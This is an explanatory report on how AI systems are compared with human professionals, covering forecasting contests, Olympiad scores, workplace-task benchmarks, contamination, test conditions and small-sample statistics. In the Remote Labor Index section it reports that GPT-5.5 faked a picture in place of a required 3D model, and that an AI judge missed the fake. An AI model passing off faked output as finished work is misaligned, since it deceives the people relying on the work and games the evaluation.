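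How AI compares with human forecasters also depends on the type of question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. The post also cites experts who thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as what would follow if a certain party won.

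### People who enter contests

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI with its user community and with professional forecasters it selects. The professionals are much harder to beat. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models could pass the community by April 2026 but would not pass the professionals until mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots trailed the professionals in all four quarters from July 2024 to June 2025, and that the gap was statistically clear in three of them.

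The site's seasonal Metaculus Cup is open to people and AI systems, and on 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that other AI systems came second and fifth and people came third and fourth, among hundreds of entrants. The field included some very good forecasters.

But those people had chosen to enter, and the human participants shared a prize of only $5,000. The fifth-placed entrant, the AI company FutureSearch, had made more than that since June by betting on a prediction market. Strong forecasters who can earn more elsewhere may not enter, and no one knows how they would have ranked.

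The winner is also the best of several AI entries, and one contest is not enough to tell skill from luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such wins to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head competition. Its author works with Preseen, an AI company that came third in the spring 2026 cup, so this caution goes against his interest. But he also thinks AI forecasters are now close to human performance, and the cup result supports that view.

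Selection is much stricter at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where each country sends up to six school pupils, usually after several rounds of national competition. At the 2026 Olympiad, 7 of the 666 contestants scored full marks. A system with full marks would outrank the other 659, or 98.9% of the field, and tie with those seven. If half of the tied contestants were counted as ranking below the system, its percentile rank would rise to 99.5%.

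Such a rank would place the system among the world's best young problem-solvers, but it would not show where the system stands among professional mathematicians, who never took the exam and spend much of their time on unsolved problems. The exam also could not show whether the system was better than the seven, because nobody can score above full marks.

It also matters who marked the AI's answers. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores of 35 out of 42. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, but OpenAI asked three former medallists to mark its answers, so its score was a company claim. Any score a company announces for the 2026 problems is also a company claim unless the coordinators marked the answers.

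### Estimating how the whole world would do

To get around narrow samples, Romero and colleagues propose estimating how the whole world population would do on a question, then using those estimates to build scales for measuring both people and AI.

Their data come from five sources. Two are large international school tests, PISA and TIMSS. The third, ICAR, is a set of free reasoning tests whose original sample was mostly students, about three-quarters of them in the United States. The fourth is a two-minute reasoning test that about 168,000 British adults took for the UK Biobank health study. The fifth, ReliabilityBench, has 401 questions that 189 people in Britain and the United States answered. The researchers kept only questions that people can answer from the text alone.

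For each question, the researchers give a language model the wording, the correct answer, a description of the people who took the test and the percentage who got it right. They then ask the model to estimate what percentage of the world population would get it right, allowing for age, schooling, health, language and how much people forget after leaving school. For example, 19% of 15-year-olds in PISA could work out a man's walking speed from a formula, and the model has to use that figure to estimate the percentage for the world population.

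The researchers convert the estimated success rate *p* into a level of difficulty:

*L* = −log*ᴮ*(*p*).

With a base *B* of 10, a question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in 100 can answer is at level 2. A language model also rates what each question demands in 18 areas, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of applied sciences, on a scale from 0 to "5 or more". Comparing these ratings with the estimated success rates shows how much harder each step really is.

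The steps between levels are very unequal. Each extra level makes success about 32 times rarer for "volume", which reflects how long a task takes a competent person, but only 1.6 times rarer for comprehension. Over two levels, success becomes about 1,000 times rarer for volume and 2.6 times rarer for comprehension. Without this correction, an AI system at level 3 in both areas would look equally advanced in both, although far fewer people can reach that level in volume than in comprehension.

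The weak point is the language model's guess about the world. To test it, the researchers gave models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points when assuming that everyone would do as well as the subgroup.

On TIMSS, where the subgroups were countries, the models' predictions were off by 12 to 16 points and had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results. Using each country's own success rate, without a language model, gave an average error of about 13 points and a correlation of 0.83. The models therefore added little or nothing on the test most like the real task, which is to move from one population to a very different one. The correlation between predictions and true results was about 0.59 for a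 group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

No one can check the final step, because nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's population. The models' estimates also differ. On ICAR, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the actual test-takers' results by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's differed by 34. A scale built from one model's estimates could look quite different from one built from the other's.

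A perfect scale of this kind would also set a low bar for professional work. Romero and colleagues note that a population of all ages and states of health includes babies and people with cognitive decline, which makes "human level" easier for AI to reach. They see the world population as a way to fix the scale's units, much as the size of the Earth once fixed the metre. Researchers could then place specific groups, such as accountants, on the scale, but they would have to test those groups first.

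## Choosing the tasks: exam questions, set assignments and whole projects

An AI system's rank also depends on the tasks in the test. An exam question has a known answer and takes minutes. A set assignment comes with instructions and files, takes hours, and produces something an employer could use, such as a spreadsheet or memo. A whole project runs from a client's brief to the finished product and can take days or weeks. Longer tasks are closer to real work, but they cost more to run and are harder to mark, so testers leave out a lot of what professionals do.

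### How tasks get into a test

Testers often start with an official list of occupations. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of office work, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) used the US government's occupational classification to define 55 fields for *Agents' Last Exam*, a project led by the University of California, Berkeley. They then asked professionals for past projects that had taken them days or weeks. The 130 tasks in *JobBench* (2026) instead come from work that people in 35 occupations said they would like to hand over to AI.

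Testers then filter the work, usually for digital tasks, because the AI systems can't do physical work. This excludes nursing and construction, as well as the physical parts of desk jobs, such as an engineer's site visit.

They also want self-contained tasks, with everything needed in the instructions and files. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval with two other tests of professional work, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. In all three, the AI gets one fixed set of instructions and hands in one set of results. It can't ask the client what a vague sentence means, show anyone a draft or check a figure with a colleague. Choosing self-contained tasks therefore excludes client contact, unclear instructions and teamwork.

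Someone also has to be able to mark the result. Sun and colleagues would reject the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody could mark it objectively, but they would accept rebuilding an existing game, since a computer can compare the copy with the original. This filter favours work with a known answer over work that depends on taste or judgement. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so it has a lot of design, video and audio. According to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*, the index's developers also left out customer service, project management and anything with live human contact because these are even harder to automate. The index can't confirm this, since it has no results for such work.

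Cost and time limit the length of tasks. A single attempt at one task in Agents' Last Exam costs $3 to $10 on average and can take hours, so nobody is likely to test an assignment that runs for six months. Testers also leave out very short tasks. Sun and colleagues consider a task too narrow if it only involves applying a colour filter to a video, and GDPval's developers wanted tasks that would take well over five minutes. AI can probably do many of these small jobs easily, so leaving them out may lower its scores.

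By a rough estimate from the McKinsey Global Institute's figures, a test without physical work or contact with people can represent little more than 42% of US work hours, even before testers remove tasks that are too long or too hard to mark.

A benchmark can cover many fields but have only a few tasks in each. The latest version of Agents' Last Exam has 122 public tasks for its 55 fields, or about two per field. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists 19 tasks in business and finance but only two in law. The overall score gives some indication of how well a model does digital work in general, but two tasks are too few to show how good it is at law.

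### Tasks chosen because AI fails them

A test that every model passes can't show which model is better. Many testers therefore use adversarial selection: they keep tasks that current AI models fail, or rewrite tasks until the models fail them. Brand and Burnham report that the developers of APEX-Agents used language models to help make its tasks harder, and say it is unclear how far this moved the tasks from ordinary work.

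Suppose a tester has 1,000 tasks and the best model passes 600 of them. The tester keeps only the 400 the model failed. If the model gives the same answers again, it will score zero on the finished test, even though it passed 60% of the original tasks.

A model and a group of professionals might each pass 600 of 1,000 tasks, after which the tester keeps only the 400 that the model failed. If the professionals' failures are unrelated to the model's, they will pass about 60% of those 400, and the test will show a large human lead even though the two scored the same on the full set. But if the model mostly failed tasks that are hard for everyone, the professionals might pass only 100 of the 400, or 25%. The tester has to give professionals the final set of tasks to find out which is true.

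Adversarial selection also collects faulty tasks, such as those with a wrong answer key. No model can pass them, so they all survive the filter. If *f* is the share of faulty tasks at the start and *p* is the share of all tasks that the model passes, the faulty share of the final test is

*f* / (1 − *p*).

Adversarial selection, which keeps only the tasks a model fails, raises the share of faulty tasks. If 5% of the original tasks are faulty and cannot be passed, that share rises to 12.5% when the model passes 60% of all tasks, and to 50% when it passes 90%. In the second case, nobody, human or AI, can score more than half marks on the tasks that remain. Under30CEO reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis flagged nearly half of the tasks in one popular coding test as broken, though adversarial selection may not have been the cause.

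Expert review can remove many of these faults, but a reviewer who confirms that a task can be solved hasn't measured how many professionals would solve it.

Sorting tasks after a test has a similar effect. Sun and colleagues tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using software tools. They put 38 public tasks in their hardest tier, which they describe as work on which most agents score zero, and report that agents fully pass fewer than 1% of these tasks on average. That figure is low partly because of how they define the tier. The best agent in the study passed 24.0% of the public tasks overall.

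### Tasks that leak into training data

If a test's tasks and answers are online, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model's score may then reflect memory as well as skill. A developer can also train a model on tasks very similar to those in the test, which raises its score more than its ability to do the job.

Keeping tasks private reduces this risk. The Remote Labor Index has published 10 of its 240 projects, and Agents' Last Exam had released 150 of 1,490 tasks by June 2026. By contrast, all 480 APEX-Agents tasks are public. But outsiders can't check private tasks for errors. Sun and colleagues plan to release some private tasks at regular intervals and retire old public ones.

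Answers can also leak during the test if the AI can search the web. Some of the freelance work in the Remote Labor Index is online, so its developers block the relevant sites, but copies may exist elsewhere. Other answers become available as time passes. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks are set at a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

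Testers can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. Mercor did this for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. In a late-September 2026 copy of its *APEX Benchmarks*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.5% on the original questions and 60.5% on the extended test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell less, from 86.6% to 73.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 85.8% to 48.2%.

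Contamination could explain these drops. Buntz (2026), in *How OpenAI’s recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic’s gated Claude Mythos*, had already raised it as a concern for BrowseComp. But the new questions may instead be harder, in which case better models would lose fewer points. Either way, three models that scored almost the same on the old questions were up to 25 points apart on the new test.

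### Four tests built from assignments and projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing whole projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced it to measure whether AI's progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning carries over to paid work. Scale AI, which developed it with the Center for AI Safety, chose freelance jobs because each has a clear brief, a price and a finished product. The projects took freelancers 29 hours on average, but the median was about 11.5 hours, so a few very long jobs pull up the average. One of the longest, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, took 60 hours.

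Each freelancer had worked at least 2,000 hours on the platform Upwork and earned at least $23,000 there. When AI work was judged against theirs, the best score rose from 2.5% at launch to 15.8% less than eight months later, and to 41.3% in November 2026.

Better test conditions may explain part of that rise. The first AI systems had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety later gave systems up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise the work. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% with a longer time limit and more software, so those two changes did not help much by themselves.

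The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D but used an image generator to fake a picture of it. Spotting the fake required opening the 3D file, and AI judges are still bad at operating 3D software.

APEX-Agents, also from Mercor, uses shorter assignments in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its 480 tasks are set in 33 simulated workplaces, and professionals estimated that they take one to two hours each on average (*APEX-Agents*, 2026). The instructions are clear, but the files include duplicates and unrelated, half-finished work. An AI judge checks the results against a rubric. This is probably more reliable here than in design work, because about 90% of the answers are text and the criteria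 are mostly factual.

The best model scored 24.0% in January 2026. In the late-September copy of Mercor's leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5%, too close to tell which was better. The leaderboard links to a newer version of the tasks, so better models may not account for all of the increase since January.

Agents' Last Exam is the Berkeley study behind the July 2026 PYMNTS news story *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. Computer programs mark most of the work by comparing it with an expert's. On many tasks, the agent must meet a certain condition to get any marks. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would cause a collision. The main result counts only tasks with full marks.

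The 24.0% behind the headline was the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which newer models soon beat. On 15 July, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported 30.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By late November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 45.9% on version 1.1 of the test, which may be somewhat easier for the leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on the first version, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, and 43.4% on version 1.1, while GPT-6 Astra went from 34.2% to 42.6%.

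SemiAnalysis published the GDPx benchmark on 2 November 2026. It covers 11 equally weighted fields, including chip design, biology, software, finance and law. Models have up to eight hours per task by default, and their scores are success rates over three attempts. In one finance assignment, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files.

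Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first on GDPx with 12%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, so Opus 5.5 must have averaged about 15% in the other nine fields. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Without cybersecurity, biology and alignment (tests of whether a model keeps to the rules it is given), GPT-6 Astra would have come first. The GDPx score therefore partly measures what companies allow their models to do.

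The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. These firms know the fields well, but they benefit when a test shows that models need more training.

| Test | Tasks | Human time per task | What counts as success | Newest leading score | Human results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 29 hours on average | Work at least as good as a freelancer's | 41.3% | One freelancer per project, who sets the standard |
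| APEX-Agents | 480 at launch | About 1–2 hours | An AI judge's pass on a rubric | 75.5% | Experts did some tasks to estimate times |
| Agents' Last Exam | 122 public | Hours to weeks | Full marks | 45.9% | Experts supplied model answers |
| GDPx | Tasks in 11 fields | Not reported | A pass within the time limit | 12% | None reported |

### What a score shows without human results

Yiyou Sun told a reporter that his team built Agents' Last Exam to check predictions that AI agents would surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. But its main results cover only AI systems and show how much of the work they can finish. Comparing them with people would require a second group of professionals to do the same tasks and be marked the same way.

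APEX-Agents and GDPx have the same gap. In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer's work is the standard, so people score 100% by definition. The index also includes only projects that a freelancer completed, so jobs that freelancers gave up on don't count against them.

A score of zero is hard to interpret without human scores. Nobody can score below zero, so a model that scores zero in law has a percentile rank of zero, even if every lawyer would also score zero. In that case, counting half of the tied people as scoring lower would put the model at the 50th percentile.

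The model's 12% could place it anywhere among professionals, depending on how many of the tasks they would pass. Qualified people sometimes score very low on such tests, and at least one of Mercor's 12 accountants scored zero. High scores don't establish rank either, because 75.5% on APEX-Agents would be a poor result if most bankers, consultants and lawyers could score 90%.

These scores can still help someone decide what to delegate. By GDPx's standard, a manager who gave such assignments to Claude Opus 5.5 and used the results unchecked would get acceptable work about one time in eight. The scores also show which models are better and how quickly models improve, provided the tasks and conditions stay the same.

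### Why the scores are so far apart

Scores vary more between these tests than between leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on APEX-Agents, 43.4% on Agents' Last Exam and 12% on GDPx. It scored 9.2% on a test of tax work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), where Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 10.8%.

There is only weak evidence that task length explains the differences in AI's scores. In February 2026, the best scores were 30% on APEX-Agents, whose tasks take people about two hours, and 74% on GDPval, whose tasks take about seven. The Center for AI Safety also compared projects within the Remote Labor Index and found that AI did no worse on those that had taken people longer. The models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes. Length does seem to matter in software, where researchers have used it to measure AI's progress.

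All-or-nothing grading has a much clearer effect on scores. On version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available marks but full marks on only 45.9% of the tasks. The gap is wider in GDP.pdf, a set of 100 questions about professional documents. Surge AI reports that GPT-5.5 met 77% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 25% of the questions. The best all-criteria score has since risen only to 33.4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*.

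JobBench has 4,631 criteria for its 130 tasks, or about 36 per task. Suppose a worker meets each criterion with probability *q*, and success on one says nothing about the others. The chance of meeting all 36 is

*q*³⁶.

A worker who meets 95% of the criteria would complete only 16% of tasks perfectly, while one who meets 99% would complete 70%. Real mistakes tend to come in groups, so perfect work is more common than these figures suggest. Still, a small gain in reliability can cause a large jump in the score. A human professional who rarely makes mistakes could also get a low score under the same rule.

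Strict marking makes sense when one mistake ruins the work, as with a collision in a cutting machine, but less so for a draft that a colleague would normally check and correct.

Missing context probably explains much of the remaining difference. Models now do well on APEX-Agents despite its messy files, so searching through clutter can't explain all of it. APEX-Agents tells the model what to produce, while in Surge AI's tax test the client may not know what to ask. The tax test has 50 assignments and 1,789 files in total, and a model must meet at least 95% of the criteria to pass.

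In one assignment, a woman who moved out of her condo in August 2024 wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but she would lose it if the sale were delayed past August 2027. None of GPT-6 Astra's five answers included that deadline, while all of Claude Opus 5.5's did. In another assignment, a company believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log lists crews in five states, so it may owe taxes in all five.

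Sun and colleagues found something similar when they examined the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. About three-quarters of the failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that the model's main weakness was its knowledge of the field rather than its ability to carry out the steps.

These comparisons can't separate the effect of missing context from the effects of other differences between the tests. GDPx and the tax test are also much newer than APEX-Agents, whose best score was 24% when it was new, so their low scores may rise just as quickly. A tester could measure the effect of context directly by giving models the same tax assignments twice, once as they are and once with a list of the issues to investigate.

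## Giving people and AI the same test

Human results can show where an AI system ranks only if people and AI took much the same test. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares AI-written programs with the work of contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. Both solved the same problems under the official marking rules, but the contestants had five hours to divide among three problems, while the AI gave one response per run. Having time to test and fix their programs helped the contestants, but the time limit also put them under pressure. The paper lists these differences in a table.

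### Seven conditions to check

| Condition | Makes AI look better | Makes people look better | What to look for in a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Only the AI sees the marking criteria | Only people can ask what a question means | The full instructions for each side |
| Practice | Testers refine the AI's prompt on sample tasks, but people start cold | People do a trial task, but the AI gets no examples | Any mention of pilot or practice tasks |
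| Time | People have to rush | A time limit cuts off the AI's work | Time allowed and time spent |
| Tools and internet | Only the AI can search or run code | People have software that the AI can't operate | A list of tools for each side |
| Pay | People get nothing, or a flat fee | People get bonuses, but the AI has a tiny computing budget | The amount, and what earns a bonus |
| Attempts | The AI's score is its best of several | The human score is the best person's | The number of runs, and whether scores are averages |
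| Help | People work alone, but AI agents check each other | People ask colleagues or use AI | Rules on help, and how testers enforced them |

The format of the questions can matter as much as the instructions. Someone who knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 50% on open questions, but an average of 62.5% on multiple-choice questions with four options. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), when OpenAI tested its o3 model in 2025, it turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory procedures into open questions to make it harder and more realistic. Human scores on the multiple-choice version would probably have been too high for a fair comparison with o3's scores on the open questions.

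Professionals rarely work in a test interface, so they need practice using one. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), people and AI systems had to build AI agents for seven business tasks, such as checking supplier invoices against contracts. Before handing in their work, people could check that their software would connect to the marking system. Without this check, a technical slip could have lost them marks even if they understood the business well.

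Giving people and AI the same time limit can put one side at a disadvantage. In Mercor's accounting study, Claude Opus 5 needed no more than ten minutes for each close of the books, but that limit would have sharply lowered the accountants' scores. Three hours would have been enough for most of the accountants, but the model could have done each close at least 18 times in that time. Testers can instead give each side enough time that more would barely raise its score, and report how long each took.

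### Effort on both sides

People who are unpaid or in a hurry do worse than they could, which raises the AI's rank. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews 97 papers on people making decisions with AI help. Of these, 47 mention both a basic payment and a bonus, and 41 mention only a basic payment. Most of the studies weren't meant to produce a human baseline, but a flat fee gives people in a baseline study the same reason to hurry.

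Pay also affects who takes part. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cut its rate for experienced software developers from $150 to $50 an hour between two experiments. METR thinks the cut probably contributed to some developers declining to take part or withholding some of their tasks.

A test can also understate a model's ability. Running the model once with a plain prompt may miss much of what it can do. The software around the model, which gives it tools and controls what it sees at each step, can also change its score a lot. In AppSci-Bench, GPT-5.5 scored 11.9% in the researchers' own software and 33.3% in Codex, OpenAI's coding software.

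For Claude Opus 5, the effect of the software depended on the instructions. When Srivastava and colleagues told the model to test and improve its work before handing it in, it scored 45% in their own software and 59% in Anthropic's Claude Code, where it also read and wrote two to three times as much text. Without that instruction, it read and wrote about the same amount in both and scored slightly higher in the researchers' software (56% against 52%). So a low score may come from a poor match between model and software, and testers may have to try several combinations to find the best one.

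The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model completes a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt were independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, but in all five only 0.2% of the time. A company could truthfully publish any of these figures. The gaps are smaller in practice because models often fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Counting the best attempt is reasonable if the user can tell which one it is, as a programmer sometimes can by running the code. It is less reasonable if a client would have to pay a lawyer to pick the best of five contracts.

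Choosing the best attempt can also raise a model's percentile rank. Suppose a model's average attempt is at the median for professionals, scores follow a bell curve, and the model's attempts vary half as much as the professionals' scores. The best of ten attempts would average about 0.77 standard deviations above the median, or the 78th percentile, so the model would reach the top quartile without getting any better at the work. This doesn't affect Mercor's accounting result, because Claude Opus 5 got full marks every time.

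Picking the best person has the opposite effect. Two people attempted each AppSci-Bench task, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 attempted it three times. The agent's average result beat the better person on only one of the seven tasks. It beat the weaker person on four and tied on one.

### What researchers should report

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) examined how well researchers handle these choices. They used research on AI evaluation and measurement theory (how to design tests that measure what they are supposed to) to develop recommendations for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They turned the recommendations into a checklist and used it to review 115 baselines. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people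 and AI reliably.

McCaslin and colleagues cite this work on several problems with human baselines. Many baselines include too few people to estimate the human average precisely, so researchers should work out in advance how many they need to detect a difference of a given size. Some researchers recruit an unrepresentative group, or shorten the test for people to save money. Others describe a model as "above human average" without saying which humans they mean.

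STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help people misuse chemical or biological agents. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts. Most of its rules on human baselines would work for any profession. Each rule has a minimum level and a stricter one for full credit.

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | How many there were, and their qualifications | How the testers recruited them, including likely sources of bias |
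| Their results | A suitable summary, such as the average | A margin of error, the reason for choosing that summary, and any important differences from the AI's test |
| Their conditions | The time limit and the resources they could use | How the testers motivated them, how long a typical question took, and any problems, such as low effort |

Developers also have to describe how they tested the AI, including the model version, prompts and tools. For full credit, they have to include the number of runs and the limits on time or text. If they have no human baseline, they have to explain why and offer another way to interpret the score.

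These rules cover what a company discloses about its test, not how good the test is. A company could get full credit for stating clearly that it paid its experts nothing, though readers would then know that the human scores might be too low. Low human scores would make the model look more dangerous than it is in a safety test and more useful than it is in an advertisement.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three companies gave some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

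### Baseliners who secretly use AI

If baseliners secretly use a good AI model, their scores usually go up, which lowers the rank of the AI system being tested. Published estimates of the share of crowdworkers who do this range from 0% to more than 80%, depending on the platform and the task. Most of these estimates come from single studies that relied on self-reports or unreliable detection methods.

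*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It matched the chat histories of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly with their records on Prolific, a platform that recruits participants for online research. Between December 2022 and February 2026, 68% of these people used ChatGPT to help with at least one study. But ChatGPT contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the people made 64% of the assisted submissions.

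The rate of AI use could be higher in professional baselines, because AI use was more common in studies that took longer or paid more, and professional baselines usually do both. The chat histories also covered only ChatGPT, and about three-quarters of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. On the other hand, people who use ChatGPT every week probably turn to it more often than the average worker on the platform.

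Suspected AI use among participants varies widely by platform. In surveys from summer 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific of using AI, but more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They relied on signs such as pasted text, so they couldn't confirm individual cases. In a June 2026 survey of Prolific users in Germany, *Hybrid Panels* (2026) found that 6% admitted using AI to write or choose answers.

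This problem appeared early on Mechanical Turk. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers there used AI to summarise texts, a task for which chatbots are especially convenient. A follow-up later that year, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI, or making it harder by blocking copy and paste, cut this by about half.

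*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports three Prolific studies from 2025 in which about 9% of participants gave answers they had apparently taken from AI or from someone else. These participants outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Suppose an AI system scores at the median of honest participants, and scores in both groups follow equally wide bell curves. If 9% of the sample cheats and gains 1.5 standard deviations, the system falls only from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. If 80% cheats with the same gain, it falls to about the 15th.

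A ban on AI isn't strong evidence that people worked without it. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies that had clearly banned AI, and the workers were paid for all of them. Prolific's detector checks only open questions, but about half of all AI-assisted submissions involved multiple-choice answers, ratings or other fixed formats. A supervised test would be stronger evidence, as would a record of participants' keystrokes, which can show whether they typed or pasted an answer.

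### Comparing AI with a professional who uses AI

Testers could also let baseliners use AI openly. Many professionals now work with AI, and some no longer want to work without it. In an experiment that began in August 2025, METR randomly decided whether 57 software developers could use AI on each task they submitted. In surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI, and another compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

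A baseline without AI may therefore leave out the people who rely on it most. Nobody knows whether these people are better or worse than their colleagues at unaided work, so leaving them out could raise or lower AI's rank. Professionals may also get worse at working without AI as they lose practice, which would lower the baseline and raise AI's rank even if AI did not improve.

AppSci-Bench compared an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 with people who could use the same model through Claude Code. The people had about four hours per task and, like the agent, could question a simulated client. Averaged over the seven tasks, the people scored 58% and the agent 54%. The people scored higher on four tasks and the agent on three. With two people per task, such small differences could easily be due to chance.

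The largest gap was in checking invoices, where both people scored 99% and the agent averaged 72%. People also drew out 83% of the requirements that the simulated client would reveal only when asked, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 65% for Claude Opus 5. So the people who used the model for help may still have contributed something it lacked.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, also want more tests of such teams, partly because they think pitting AI against people encourages developers to replace workers. They point out that the most accurate model isn't always the best partner, since people may struggle to predict its errors.

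The right comparison depends on the question. An employer who wants to know whether an AI system can take over a task from its staff should compare the system with those staff as they work now, including any AI they use. If the system does as well alone, the staff add nothing to the quality of that work. An employer deciding whether to buy AI for its staff should compare their work with and without it. To compare AI's ability with human ability, testers need people who work without AI.

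A baseline of professionals with AI also goes out of date faster, because their performance improves whenever their tools do. A paper that uses one should report which model the professionals used and how much experience they had with it. Otherwise, "top quartile of professionals" could mean the top quartile of people using an outdated model.

### When the same conditions are unfair

Testing people and AI under identical conditions can put people at a disadvantage. Professionals normally have reference works, colleagues and knowledge of the client. A test that takes these away measures how they perform in a situation they rarely face. A ban on reference works may hurt people more than AI, because a model has learned from a huge amount of reference text during training.

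The usual reply is that a test of ability and a test of workplace performance measure different things. Suppose a tax adviser scores 60 marks alone in a test room and 85 in her office, where she can ask a colleague and has known the client for ten years. An AI system scores 70 in the test room and 75 in the office, where it has access to the firm's files. The AI does better when both have only the information in front of them, but the office scores show that the adviser would serve this client better.

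Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish testing AI alone from testing it with people. They would keep standalone tests as a fast, cheap first check and save studies with human participants for systems that are close to use. A self-driving car, for example, must drive safely by itself, but it must also share the road with human drivers and may have to hand control to a person.

The reply works only if people distinguish between the two kinds of claim. "Better than most tax advisers" sounds like a claim about advisers at work, so a company that tested them alone in a room should say so. Ability can also be hard to separate from surroundings, because knowing which book to open or which colleague to ask is part of a professional's skill.

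A workplace test also has to account for the time other people spend helping. If a colleague spends an hour checking the tax adviser's work, testers could give the AI system an hour of that colleague's time.

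## What rank a small sample can support

Even a fair test directly shows only how AI ranks among the people who took it, and a small group gives only a rough estimate of AI's rank in the whole profession. Statisticians express this imprecision with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%.

### Beating everyone in the sample

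If an AI system's true percentile rank is *p*, a person picked at random scores below it with probability *p*. The chance that it beats all of *n* people picked at random is *p*ⁿ. A system at the median would beat both of two people in one test out of four, so beating both is weak evidence that AI is above the median. It would beat all 12 of 12 people in only one test out of 4,096.

To turn a clean win into a lower limit, we look for the rank at which such a win would happen just 5% of the time:

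*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the one-sided 95% lower limit on the AI's percentile rank. If its true rank were lower, it would have had less than a one-in-20 chance of beating everyone in the sample.

| People in the sample, all beaten by the AI | Lower limit on its percentile rank |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 11 | 76% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
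| 299 | 99% |

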